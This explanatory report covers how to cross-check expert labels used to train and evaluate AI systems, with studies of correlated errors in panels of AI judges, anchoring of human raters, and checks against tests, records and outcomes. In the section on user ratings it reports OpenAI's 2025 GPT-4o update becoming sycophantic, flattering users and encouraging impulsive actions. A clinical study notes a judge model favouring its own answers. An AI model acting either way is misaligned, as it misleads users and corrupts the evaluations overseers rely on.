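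The project should look up any factual claim that neither rater can confirm on the spot. For example, if the second physician says that ibuprofen is dangerous with a common blood pressure drug, the project should check, even if the first physician has never heard of the danger. Before calling any dispute a difference of principle, the project should ask each rater what evidence would change their mind. If a rater can name some, the disagreement is at least partly about facts, and the project should look for that evidence before writing a policy.

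Sorting every dispute by cause may take too long. If two experts disagree as often as the HealthBench physicians did, 1,000 items will produce about 225 disputes, and sorting them at ten minutes each would take over 37 hours. A project could start with a random sample of 50 disputes. If 30 of those come from one unclear criterion, rewriting it will probably resolve many of the disputes outside the sample. If most are slips, a third rater's vote can settle the rest quickly. The sample should also include a few items on which the raters agreed, because an error that both raters share never appears as a dispute.

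Sorting disputes into slips and matters of principle is itself a judgement. Xu and colleagues note that raters' written reasons help to distinguish errors from legitimate variation but don't fully solve the problem. A rater may invent a principle to justify a slip, or drop a sound objection to avoid an argument. A second person can sort part of the sample independently. If the two sorters often disagree, the project should keep the original labels separate until it has better evidence.

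## Can AI models serve as the extra raters?

A second expert needs hours to label a few hundred items, but an AI judge (a language model used as a rater) can label everything the lead expert labels at almost no cost. In *SynthAVE*, Amazon researchers Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) collected 267,246 AI judgements of product information for $290.50, about a tenth of a cent each.

An AI judge may also catch mistakes that experts lack the knowledge to spot. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored educational videos. One biology video placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, but it happens before the cell starts dividing. The AI judge flagged the mistake, while all 12 people accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

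Since AI judges are cheap, a project can use several. In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies, hoping that models with different training would make different mistakes. Their panels did better than the single judge across six datasets.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested that hope with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

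The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391 on 1,000 of these items. The formula for the effective number of raters gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

To measure how much the shared errors reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same judges but independent votes. Kohli counted how often each judge gave each answer for each true answer, such as "contradiction". Some items are harder for everyone, so Kohli kept separate counts for items on which people had agreed strongly, moderately or weakly. For each item, a program then drew each judge's vote at random from that judge's counts, ignoring the other judges, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

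Kohli ran the same comparison on two more sets of 1,000 language items and on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, where the judge had to pick the better one:

| Task | Effective number | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
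| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on the main set, and only by 0.2 points. But a developer needs known answers to identify the best judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so the panel was still a better choice than a judge picked at random. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge.

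Unanimous agreement was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items of the main set and were right on 90.9% of those. They made 29 unanimous mistakes, while independent judges would have made almost none.

Replacing the simple majority vote with other methods hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7% on the main set, slightly worse than a simple majority. Weighting judges by accuracy scored 72.2%, even though Kohli used known answers to set the weights. Across all four tasks, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but lowered accuracy on another.

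The judges' error rates on the main set were all between 28% and 36%, so there was little reason to trust one much more than the rest. Correcting a mistake that most of the panel shares also requires identifying the items on which the minority is right, which a fixed weight for each judge can't do.

### Are people more independent?

Kohli also estimated that panels of people have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the models. This estimate comes from simulated panels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the 100 that people had given and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable raters. The comparison favours people because the majority of the same 100 people defined the truth, so any mistake that most of them made counted as a correct answer. None of these people were chosen as experts.

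That definition of truth affects the models' results too. On some items people were almost evenly split, so a judge who chose the second most popular answer was arguably not wrong. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the set on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

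### Do different models make different mistakes?

There are newer models than Kohli's judges, but better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models from different companies.

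Shared errors also distort comparisons between systems. If a judge model has a fact wrong, it marks answers that contain the same error as correct and accurate answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Choosing judges from different companies is the obvious remedy, and simple algebra shows why it may achieve little. Suppose two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r. The share of false claims that both accept is:

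both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of them. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate to 10% while keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared error among 15 openly available models judging true and false claims. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A project with room for one AI judge should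 probably consider a model's accuracy before who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method is to ask each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they must have made an error together. The check misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

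### Newer judges, similar errors

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, autumn 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 judgements that people had already made. The material included chemistry answers, health advice and essays by language learners. The paper also tested two models of another kind, which don't write out reasoning and only give a probability for each permitted answer.

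The different design didn't produce different errors. For one of these models, Jev, the researchers selected 84 of its most confident mistakes on graded scales. Three language models judged the same cases and gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. The panel's median score never significantly improved on the most accurate judge.

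Some of these mistakes may come from the judges' rubric. Jev and the language models scored work lower than the human raters did on six of the seven sets with graded scales, and the original raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out. If so, a clearer rubric might correct all the judges at once. But a developer could not have told from the judges' agreement that they were all too strict.

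Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied models answering questions instead of judging answers. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had average error correlations of 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on harder ones, close to Kohli's figure. In a larger pool, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen would have expected about 2% from the correlations between pairs. An effective number based on pairs may therefore underestimate how often a whole panel is wrong together.

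### AI judges on professional work

None of Kohli's tasks required professional expertise. The closest legal parallel is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models answered questions instead of grading. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went against the models that were right.

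When AI judges grade professional work, the results vary widely:

| Work judged | How AI judges compared with experts |
|---|---|
| Law exam answers | Correlation of 0.91 |
| Arguments in real legal cases | Correlation of 0.31 |
| Clinical answers to doctors' questions | Rank correlation of −0.07 for a panel of models |
| Diagnoses of hospital patients | Panel closer to the original experts than a second human panel was |
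| Replies to people in distress | Kappa of 0.73 with clinicians, who reached 0.64 with one another |

Both legal results come from *LegalScope* (2026). Human reviewers had a reference answer to grade the exam answers against, but had to rely more on their own judgement for the real cases, which may explain much of the difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a similar pattern. The median correlation between AI judges and experts was 0.69 across 13 studies, with some of the lowest correlations for open-ended counselling.

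*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. It reports that they generally agreed with specialists about which system was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 also favoured its own answers, and pooling the three models' judgments did not correct the ranking.

The favourable results also need caution. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the AI panel scored 300 diagnoses, but the second human panel rescored only 30 cases. The three judges in *DistressBench* (2026) were the best of 455 possible trios at matching the clinicians on 75 tasks. Trying that many combinations on one set of labels tends to overstate how well the best trio matches clinicians. A majority vote of three is also less noisy than one clinician's label, so the high kappa doesn't mean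 that the judges understood distress better than the clinicians did.

Scarinci and colleagues report that their panel beat each of its individual judges. They gave seven models three different prompts each, which made 21 judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. However, the comparison favored the panel. Whenever the panel agreed with the program that had generated a label, which happened for 89% of products, they accepted the label without expert review and counted it as correct.

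Their audit is more informative. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. The judges had been divided on all 12, and the expert found no errors among the 100 unanimous labels. Checking whether a product description mentions silver is much easier than judging a treatment plan, so the judges may not be as accurate on expert work.

Nearly all these figures measure how closely AI judges agree with experts. A team looking for its expert's blind spots needs to know how often a judge is right when the expert is wrong, which a high correlation doesn't show.

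### Combining people and models

A person and a model may complement each other better than two models do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was lying. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. By the effective-number formula, a person and a model count as about 1.4 independent raters, and the two models as about 1.25.

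The majority answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 78.0%. None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried came close to that figure. Across 260 combinations of dataset, method and model, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with GPT-5-mini, reported a gain of just 0.4 points over the model alone.

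Google DeepMind had more success with a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters and an AI fact-checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched its most common one. The researchers kept that most common verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the human raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences.

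| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

This worked because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 doubtful sentences, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people.

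The method has a serious gap when used to find blind spots, because people never see the sentences on which the AI is confident but wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges shared errors of this kind most often. A project that divides the work this way should still have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts.

### What happens when raters see the AI's answer?

Raters who see an AI's answer can lose the independence that made them useful. On items that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues' raters were right 36.7% of the time on their own, but only 20.6% of the time after seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons. Accuracy across all items barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the raters did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers did not design this comparison to prove cause and effect, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

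Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. Raters who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made more mistakes on sentences it had got wrong. When raters saw only its search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than working alone.

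These were online raters, who might defer more readily than professionals. Dong and colleagues tested experts by planting errors in their AI judge's scores. The 12 experts first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5, without seeing any AI output. They then saw the judge's score and reasons for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had told them that the judge could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately false. The analysis covered 26 planted scores, each at least two points away from the judge's real one.

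| | Planted errors | AI scores close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert disagreed with the AI score | 44% | 10% |
| Expert changed their own score | 21% | 17% |

The experts caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. If a judge were wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, an expert reviewing its scores at these rates would object to 44 of the errors and to 90 of the 900 correct scores. Two thirds of the objections would be mistaken, and the expert would miss 56 errors.

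However, the experts rarely changed their own scores, and only 17% of the changes they made on planted items moved towards the false score. Scoring each item before seeing the AI's score may have protected them, although the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's score first. Experts' reluctance to change their scores also limits how much a good AI judge can help, because they may keep a score they have committed to even when the AI is right.

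On scores the researchers had not changed, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's view. This evidence is weaker than it looks because one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Against references based only on the experts' blind scores, the gain was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody rescored the videos without AI help, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

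Agreement among the experts also rose, from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the judge helped, but people who have all seen the same suggestion tend to agree more whether or not the suggestion is right.

### A judge trained on the expert's labels

Developers often train an AI judge on their expert's labels or give it a rubric the expert wrote. This works well for applying the expert's standard to more items, but it is a poor check on the standard itself.

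In the earlier treatment-plan example, an AI judge trained on the expert's labels would also pass the 100 plans with the drug interaction. If the developer then corrected the judge wherever it differed from the expert, their agreement would rise, but no one would notice the interaction.

An AI judge can lose its independence through selection or prompting as well as training. If a project picks whichever of 15 models agrees best with its expert, it will tend to reject any model that disagrees with the expert's mistakes. The same happens if it keeps rewording a judge's instructions until the disagreements disappear. To choose a judge for cross-checking, a project should use items whose answers come from a source other than the expert, just as it would when choosing a second expert.

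A trained judge can still flag slips that break the expert's usual pattern, but it can't question a rule that the expert applies consistently.

A general-purpose model that has never seen the expert's labels is a better check, though it may have learned the same mistake from the textbooks the expert studied. An AI judge may be no better than another member of the profession at catching errors common to the whole profession.

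### Who should label first?

The evidence on anchoring supports this order of work:

1. The expert labels each item without seeing any AI output, and the project saves that label permanently.
2. An AI judge that has not learned from the expert labels the same items without seeing the expert's answers.
3. The expert then sees the AI's label and its supporting evidence, and can correct a slip or give a reason for disagreeing.
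4. A fresh expert labels each item still in dispute, again blind, and only then reads both sets of reasons without being told which came from the AI.
5. The fresh expert also labels a random sample of the items on which the first expert and the AI agreed.

The fresh expert matters because the first one has already taken a position, and the experts in Dong and colleagues' study seldom changed theirs. Hiding the source of the reasons should keep the fresh expert from siding with a colleague or deferring to the machine. Nobody has yet tested this full sequence against the alternatives, so the case for it is inferred from studies of its parts.

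As a rough calculation, suppose the expert is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no items and the AI on 150, and their errors have a correlation of 0.41, as in Shi and colleagues' study. Both would then be wrong on about 59 items. The AI would disagree with the expert on the expert's other 41 mistakes, compared with 85 if the errors were independent. It would also disagree on about 91 items that the expert got right.

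| | Items |
|---|---|
| Expert wrong, AI right | 41 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 91 |
| Both wrong | 59 |
| Both right | 809 |

If the first expert changes nothing, the fresh expert has 132 disputes to settle instead of 1,000 items to label. If the fresh expert is right on 90% of them, the total number of errors falls from 100 to 72. That is a useful gain from reviewing only 132 items, but 59 of the remaining errors are among the 868 items on which the first expert and the AI agreed. A random sample of 100 of those items would contain about seven errors. Whether the fresh expert notices them depends on whether their blind spots differ from those of both the first expert and the AI.

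## What do checks against other sources of labels reveal?

Experts and AI judges label an output by examining it, so they can all miss the same thing. Other kinds of evidence don't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. If every physician on a project believes that two drugs are safe together, the records of patients who took both may still show unusually frequent bleeding.

Such a source helps only if it goes wrong for different reasons than the raters do. If the physicians who wrote the records blamed the bleeding on something else, the records would repeat the error. Each kind of source also has weaknesses of its own:

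| Source | Why it can expose a shared error | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | It runs the work, while raters may only read it | It covers only what its writer thought of, or accepts only one solution |
| Record | It may contain facts that the raters never saw | People leave things out, and software can misread what they wrote |
| User's reaction | It comes from the person the output was meant for | Users may reward flattery or overlook a mistake |
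| Later outcome | It depends on what happens, whatever the raters expected | It arrives late, depends partly on luck, and exists only for plans that someone carried out |

A single outcome is weak evidence about a label because it depends partly on luck. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 treatment plans are dangerous, and that 30% of patients on a dangerous plan return to hospital within a month, compared with 10% on a safe one. Then 15 patients return from the dangerous plans and 95 from the safe ones, so a plan whose patient returns is still 86% likely to be safe. But if 30 of 100 patients on the same drug combination return, this is very unlikely to be chance. Outcomes are therefore better evidence about a kind of case than about one label. They also can't show that an expert wrongly rejected a good plan, because nobody carries out a rejected plan.

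### X-ray labels against the images

Large public collections of chest X-rays mostly get their labels from software that reads radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to look at the images and say whether they agreed with the labels. The radiologists judged 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. Each range below runs from the less to the more agreeable radiologist:

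| Label | Agreement, MIMIC-CXR | Agreement, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 80–85% | 75–85% |
| Enlarged heart | 80–95% | 50–65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55–70% | 65–70% |
| Pneumonia | 40–45% | 15–35% |
| Collapsed lung | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| Lung cancer | 15–30% | 30–40% |
| All 120 images | 52–59% | 49–50% |

Taking 20 images for each label overrepresents rare labels. Agreement would be roughly 69–73% for MIMIC-CXR and 55–57% for CheXpert if each label were weighted by how common it was in the training data that Rafferty and Rajan prepared.

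To find out which side was right, Rafferty and Rajan checked the written reports for every image that at least one radiologist had disputed. The radiologists' judgment matched the report for 61 of 71 disputed images in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert. (The published MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74, not 71, but the difference is too small to change the result.) The software had usually extracted the wrong label from the report. For example, it labelled one image "pneumonia" although the report contained the sentence "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

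The radiologists weren't a perfect reference either. Rafferty and Rajan found that the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), five radiologists looked for partial lung collapse in 500 CheXpert images and were unanimous on only 232.

Better software would not remove every conflict between reports and images. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), one group of radiologists read 1,000 sets of images and another group read the matching reports. In 433 cases, the two groups disagreed about whether anything was abnormal. One possible reason is that the radiologist who writes a report often knows the patient's history and has seen earlier scans. Agreement also depends on which part of the report the labels come from. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray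 Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels from images with labels from the report's "Impression" section, where the radiologist sums up, and found a kappa of only 0.06 to 0.35 for four conditions.

### Exam answers against the literature

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that its creators designed to be too hard for the best AI models of the time. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against published research, using its own AI literature-search agent and independent experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

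The literature is probably the better source here because it usually rests on experiments, while the question reviewers spent only a few minutes on each item, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. But papers can be wrong too, and an AI agent did part of the checking. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by the test's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), has since reportedly put the rate at about 18% for a subset that includes health questions. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the lower one doesn't refute the audit. At either rate, a system that answered everything correctly would lose a large share of the marks.

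Ríos traces the errors to the creators' rule of keeping only questions that leading models got "wrong". Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly, 95 of those pass the filter. All 50 faulty questions pass too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 34% of the 145 that remain, up from 5% of the submissions. Each disagreement between a model and an official answer was a reason to check that answer, but under the selection rule it counted as a sign of difficulty.

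### Automated tests against code reviewers

Software tests are an attractive second source because they run in seconds and aren't affected by fatigue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared them with human review. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the projects' code.

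The conflict is smaller than it sounds, since 11 of the 15 had also failed the tests. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them also had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is stronger evidence because its reviewers were four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years earlier, and didn't tell them who had written any of the changes.

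The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than their adjusted scores. The gap was 35 points without the adjustment, so using human changes with a known history helped METR avoid blaming the models for all of the maintainers' strictness.

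Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers never accept an unsuitable change. If they accepted 10% of unsuitable changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of all changes were suitable ((0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10)), instead of 50% (0.34 / 0.68). METR also told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, which may have made them more willing to accept the changes.

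The tests and the maintainers' reviews covered different things, so neither source was simply right. Many rejections were about style or project standards, which the tests were never meant to cover. Maintainers rejected other changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which were real faults that the tests had missed. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work.

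Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, and they found a valid change for only one of 27 tasks. A team that never reviews failed changes can't know whether its own tests reject valid solutions as rarely.

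### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts often give feedback by rating research proposals, but they seldom learn how the research turned out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average. An AI agent had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. Experts had already scored the ideas from 1 to 10, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

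| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.9 points, while the human ideas' scores barely fell. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain that difference, because they scored both groups. Poor execution is also an unlikely explanation, since reviewers judged the two groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every quality, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

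The first reviewers seem to have shared an error, because they tended to assume that a proposed method would work. After the experiments, reviewers saw weak results and noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. A developer who trained a model on the first set of scores would have rewarded proposals for sounding effective.

The early scores also hardly predicted which ideas in each group would do well. Correlations between early and later scores ranged from −0.39 to 0.21. But with 24 ideas, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the early ratings may have had some predictive value that this study was too small to detect.

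The later scores for effectiveness deserve more trust than the earlier ones because the reviewers could see experimental results. But the later scores were still expert opinions, and an experiment can't settle how exciting an idea is. All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, so ratings may be more or less reliable in other fields.

### User ratings against expert testers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but automated evaluations looked good and a small group of users who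 tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI gives no figures for how many testers had doubts or how strongly users preferred the update, so the size of the disagreement is unknown. The testers were closer to the truth, but none had explicitly flagged the problem, sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. A single case also can't show how often a tester's vague unease is a false alarm.

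The user ratings in the trial before release were a weaker check than they seemed, because the update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the trial then looks like a success. A project with one expert has the same problem when that expert labels both the training data and the test data.

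The timing of user feedback also mattered. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls quitting a job brave and regret quitting a month later, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns like the testers', even when user trials look good, and to testing specifically for sycophancy. Sycophancy tests make an expert's unease useful in the long run because they can be repeated for every new version.

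### A procedure for an agent project

These cases suggest a way to organise cross-checks, although no study has tested the whole procedure:

1. **Record where each label came from.** The record should include who or what produced the label, what information they had, and which version of the rubric or test they used. Otherwise, a project may count three labels extracted from the same medical report as three independent opinions, or check a model with the kind of feedback that trained it.
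2. **Have different sources label the same items independently.** Reviewers shouldn't know the test results. The project should mix in some cases with known answers, as METR did with the human changes, and some that a test would normally screen out.
3. **Compare the sources by type of case.** The direction of each conflict matters as well as the number.
4. **Investigate the conflicts and a random sample of the agreements.** This needs a further source wherever possible, because asking the same two again will mostly produce the same answers.
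5. **Correct the rubric or the test as well as the label.** Then relabel every item that the change affects.

Suppose an agent fixes software bugs, and a lead engineer and a set of automated tests judge the same 400 fixes:

| Type of fix | Fixes | Tests pass, engineer rejects | Tests fail, engineer accepts | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen layout | 150 | 6 | 3 | 6% |
| Calculations | 150 | 9 | 6 | 10% |
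| Dates and time zones | 100 | 5 | 31 | 36% |
| All | 400 | 20 | 40 | 15% |

The engineer accepted 31 fixes for dates and time zones that failed the tests, a pattern that the overall figure of 15% might hide. Either the engineer tends to miss bugs of this kind or the tests are too strict. The team can find out by running the 31 fixes with users' clocks set to different countries' time zones. If, say, 27 of them show the wrong date, the engineer was usually wrong, but if they all work, the tests need correcting.

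Changing the 27 labels would fix only those items. If an AI judge applies the engineer's rubric to thousands of outputs during training, it will keep accepting the same fault until someone adds a criterion about time zones. The team should test the new rubric on fresh items, because a rule written to explain old conflicts can fit them too closely.

### Why checking only conflicts isn't enough

The engineer and the tests agreed on 340 of the 400 fixes, but both could be wrong about some of those 340. For example, a few fixes might write users' passwords to a log file. If the tests don't check for this and the engineer doesn't look for it, those fixes won't appear in a list of conflicts.

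Suppose a security specialist examines a random 60 of the 340 agreements and finds three with this fault. That rate of 5% suggests about 17 faults among all the agreements. If the conflicts had already shown the engineer to be wrong on 35 fixes, adding these 17 would raise the engineer's estimated error rate from 9% to 13%. The estimate is rough, because finding three faults in 60 is compatible with about 4 to 47 hidden faults.

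In their X-ray study, Rafferty and Rajan compared the written reports with the disputed images only, so nobody checked whether the label and both radiologists were all wrong on any of the other 99 images.

Checking only conflicts can also make an AI system look better than it is. Suppose a system matches the official answers to 80 of 100 questions. The developer rechecks the 20 mismatches, finds eight where the system was right and the official answer was wrong, and raises the score to 88. If the system and the official answer are both wrong on five of the 80 matches, the true score is 83. Rechecking mismatches can only raise a score, because the errors that would lower it are among the matches.

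### When nobody will ever see the outcome

Some plans are too expensive to carry out, and some consequences take decades to appear, but a project can still pay to have a few proposals carried out. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for each idea, before computing costs. At that price, a developer with 1,000 rated proposals might have ten carried out. It should choose them at random from both high and low scores, because testing only the favourites would miss any good idea that the experts had scored low.

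The project can check its experts with fewer resources by giving them old proposals with the results removed and seeing how well their ratings predict what happened. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to estimate how effective new ideas will be. Both methods work only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones, and published research is a biased sample because failed experiments often go unreported.

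Someone can usually check parts of a plan even when nobody can test the whole. One of the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a quick search would have revealed. A project can also plant known faults in otherwise sound outputs and count how many the experts catch. This measures how carefully they look for faults that somebody already knows about, so a high catch rate doesn't show that they would catch others.

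After these checks, some judgements will still rest on opinion alone, such as whether a safety plan would work against an AI system far more capable than any that exists. The project should report any consensus on these judgements as agreement, not accuracy, and watch for evidence that would change the experts' minds. Until such evidence appears, it is safer to use these labels mainly for decisions the project can reverse.
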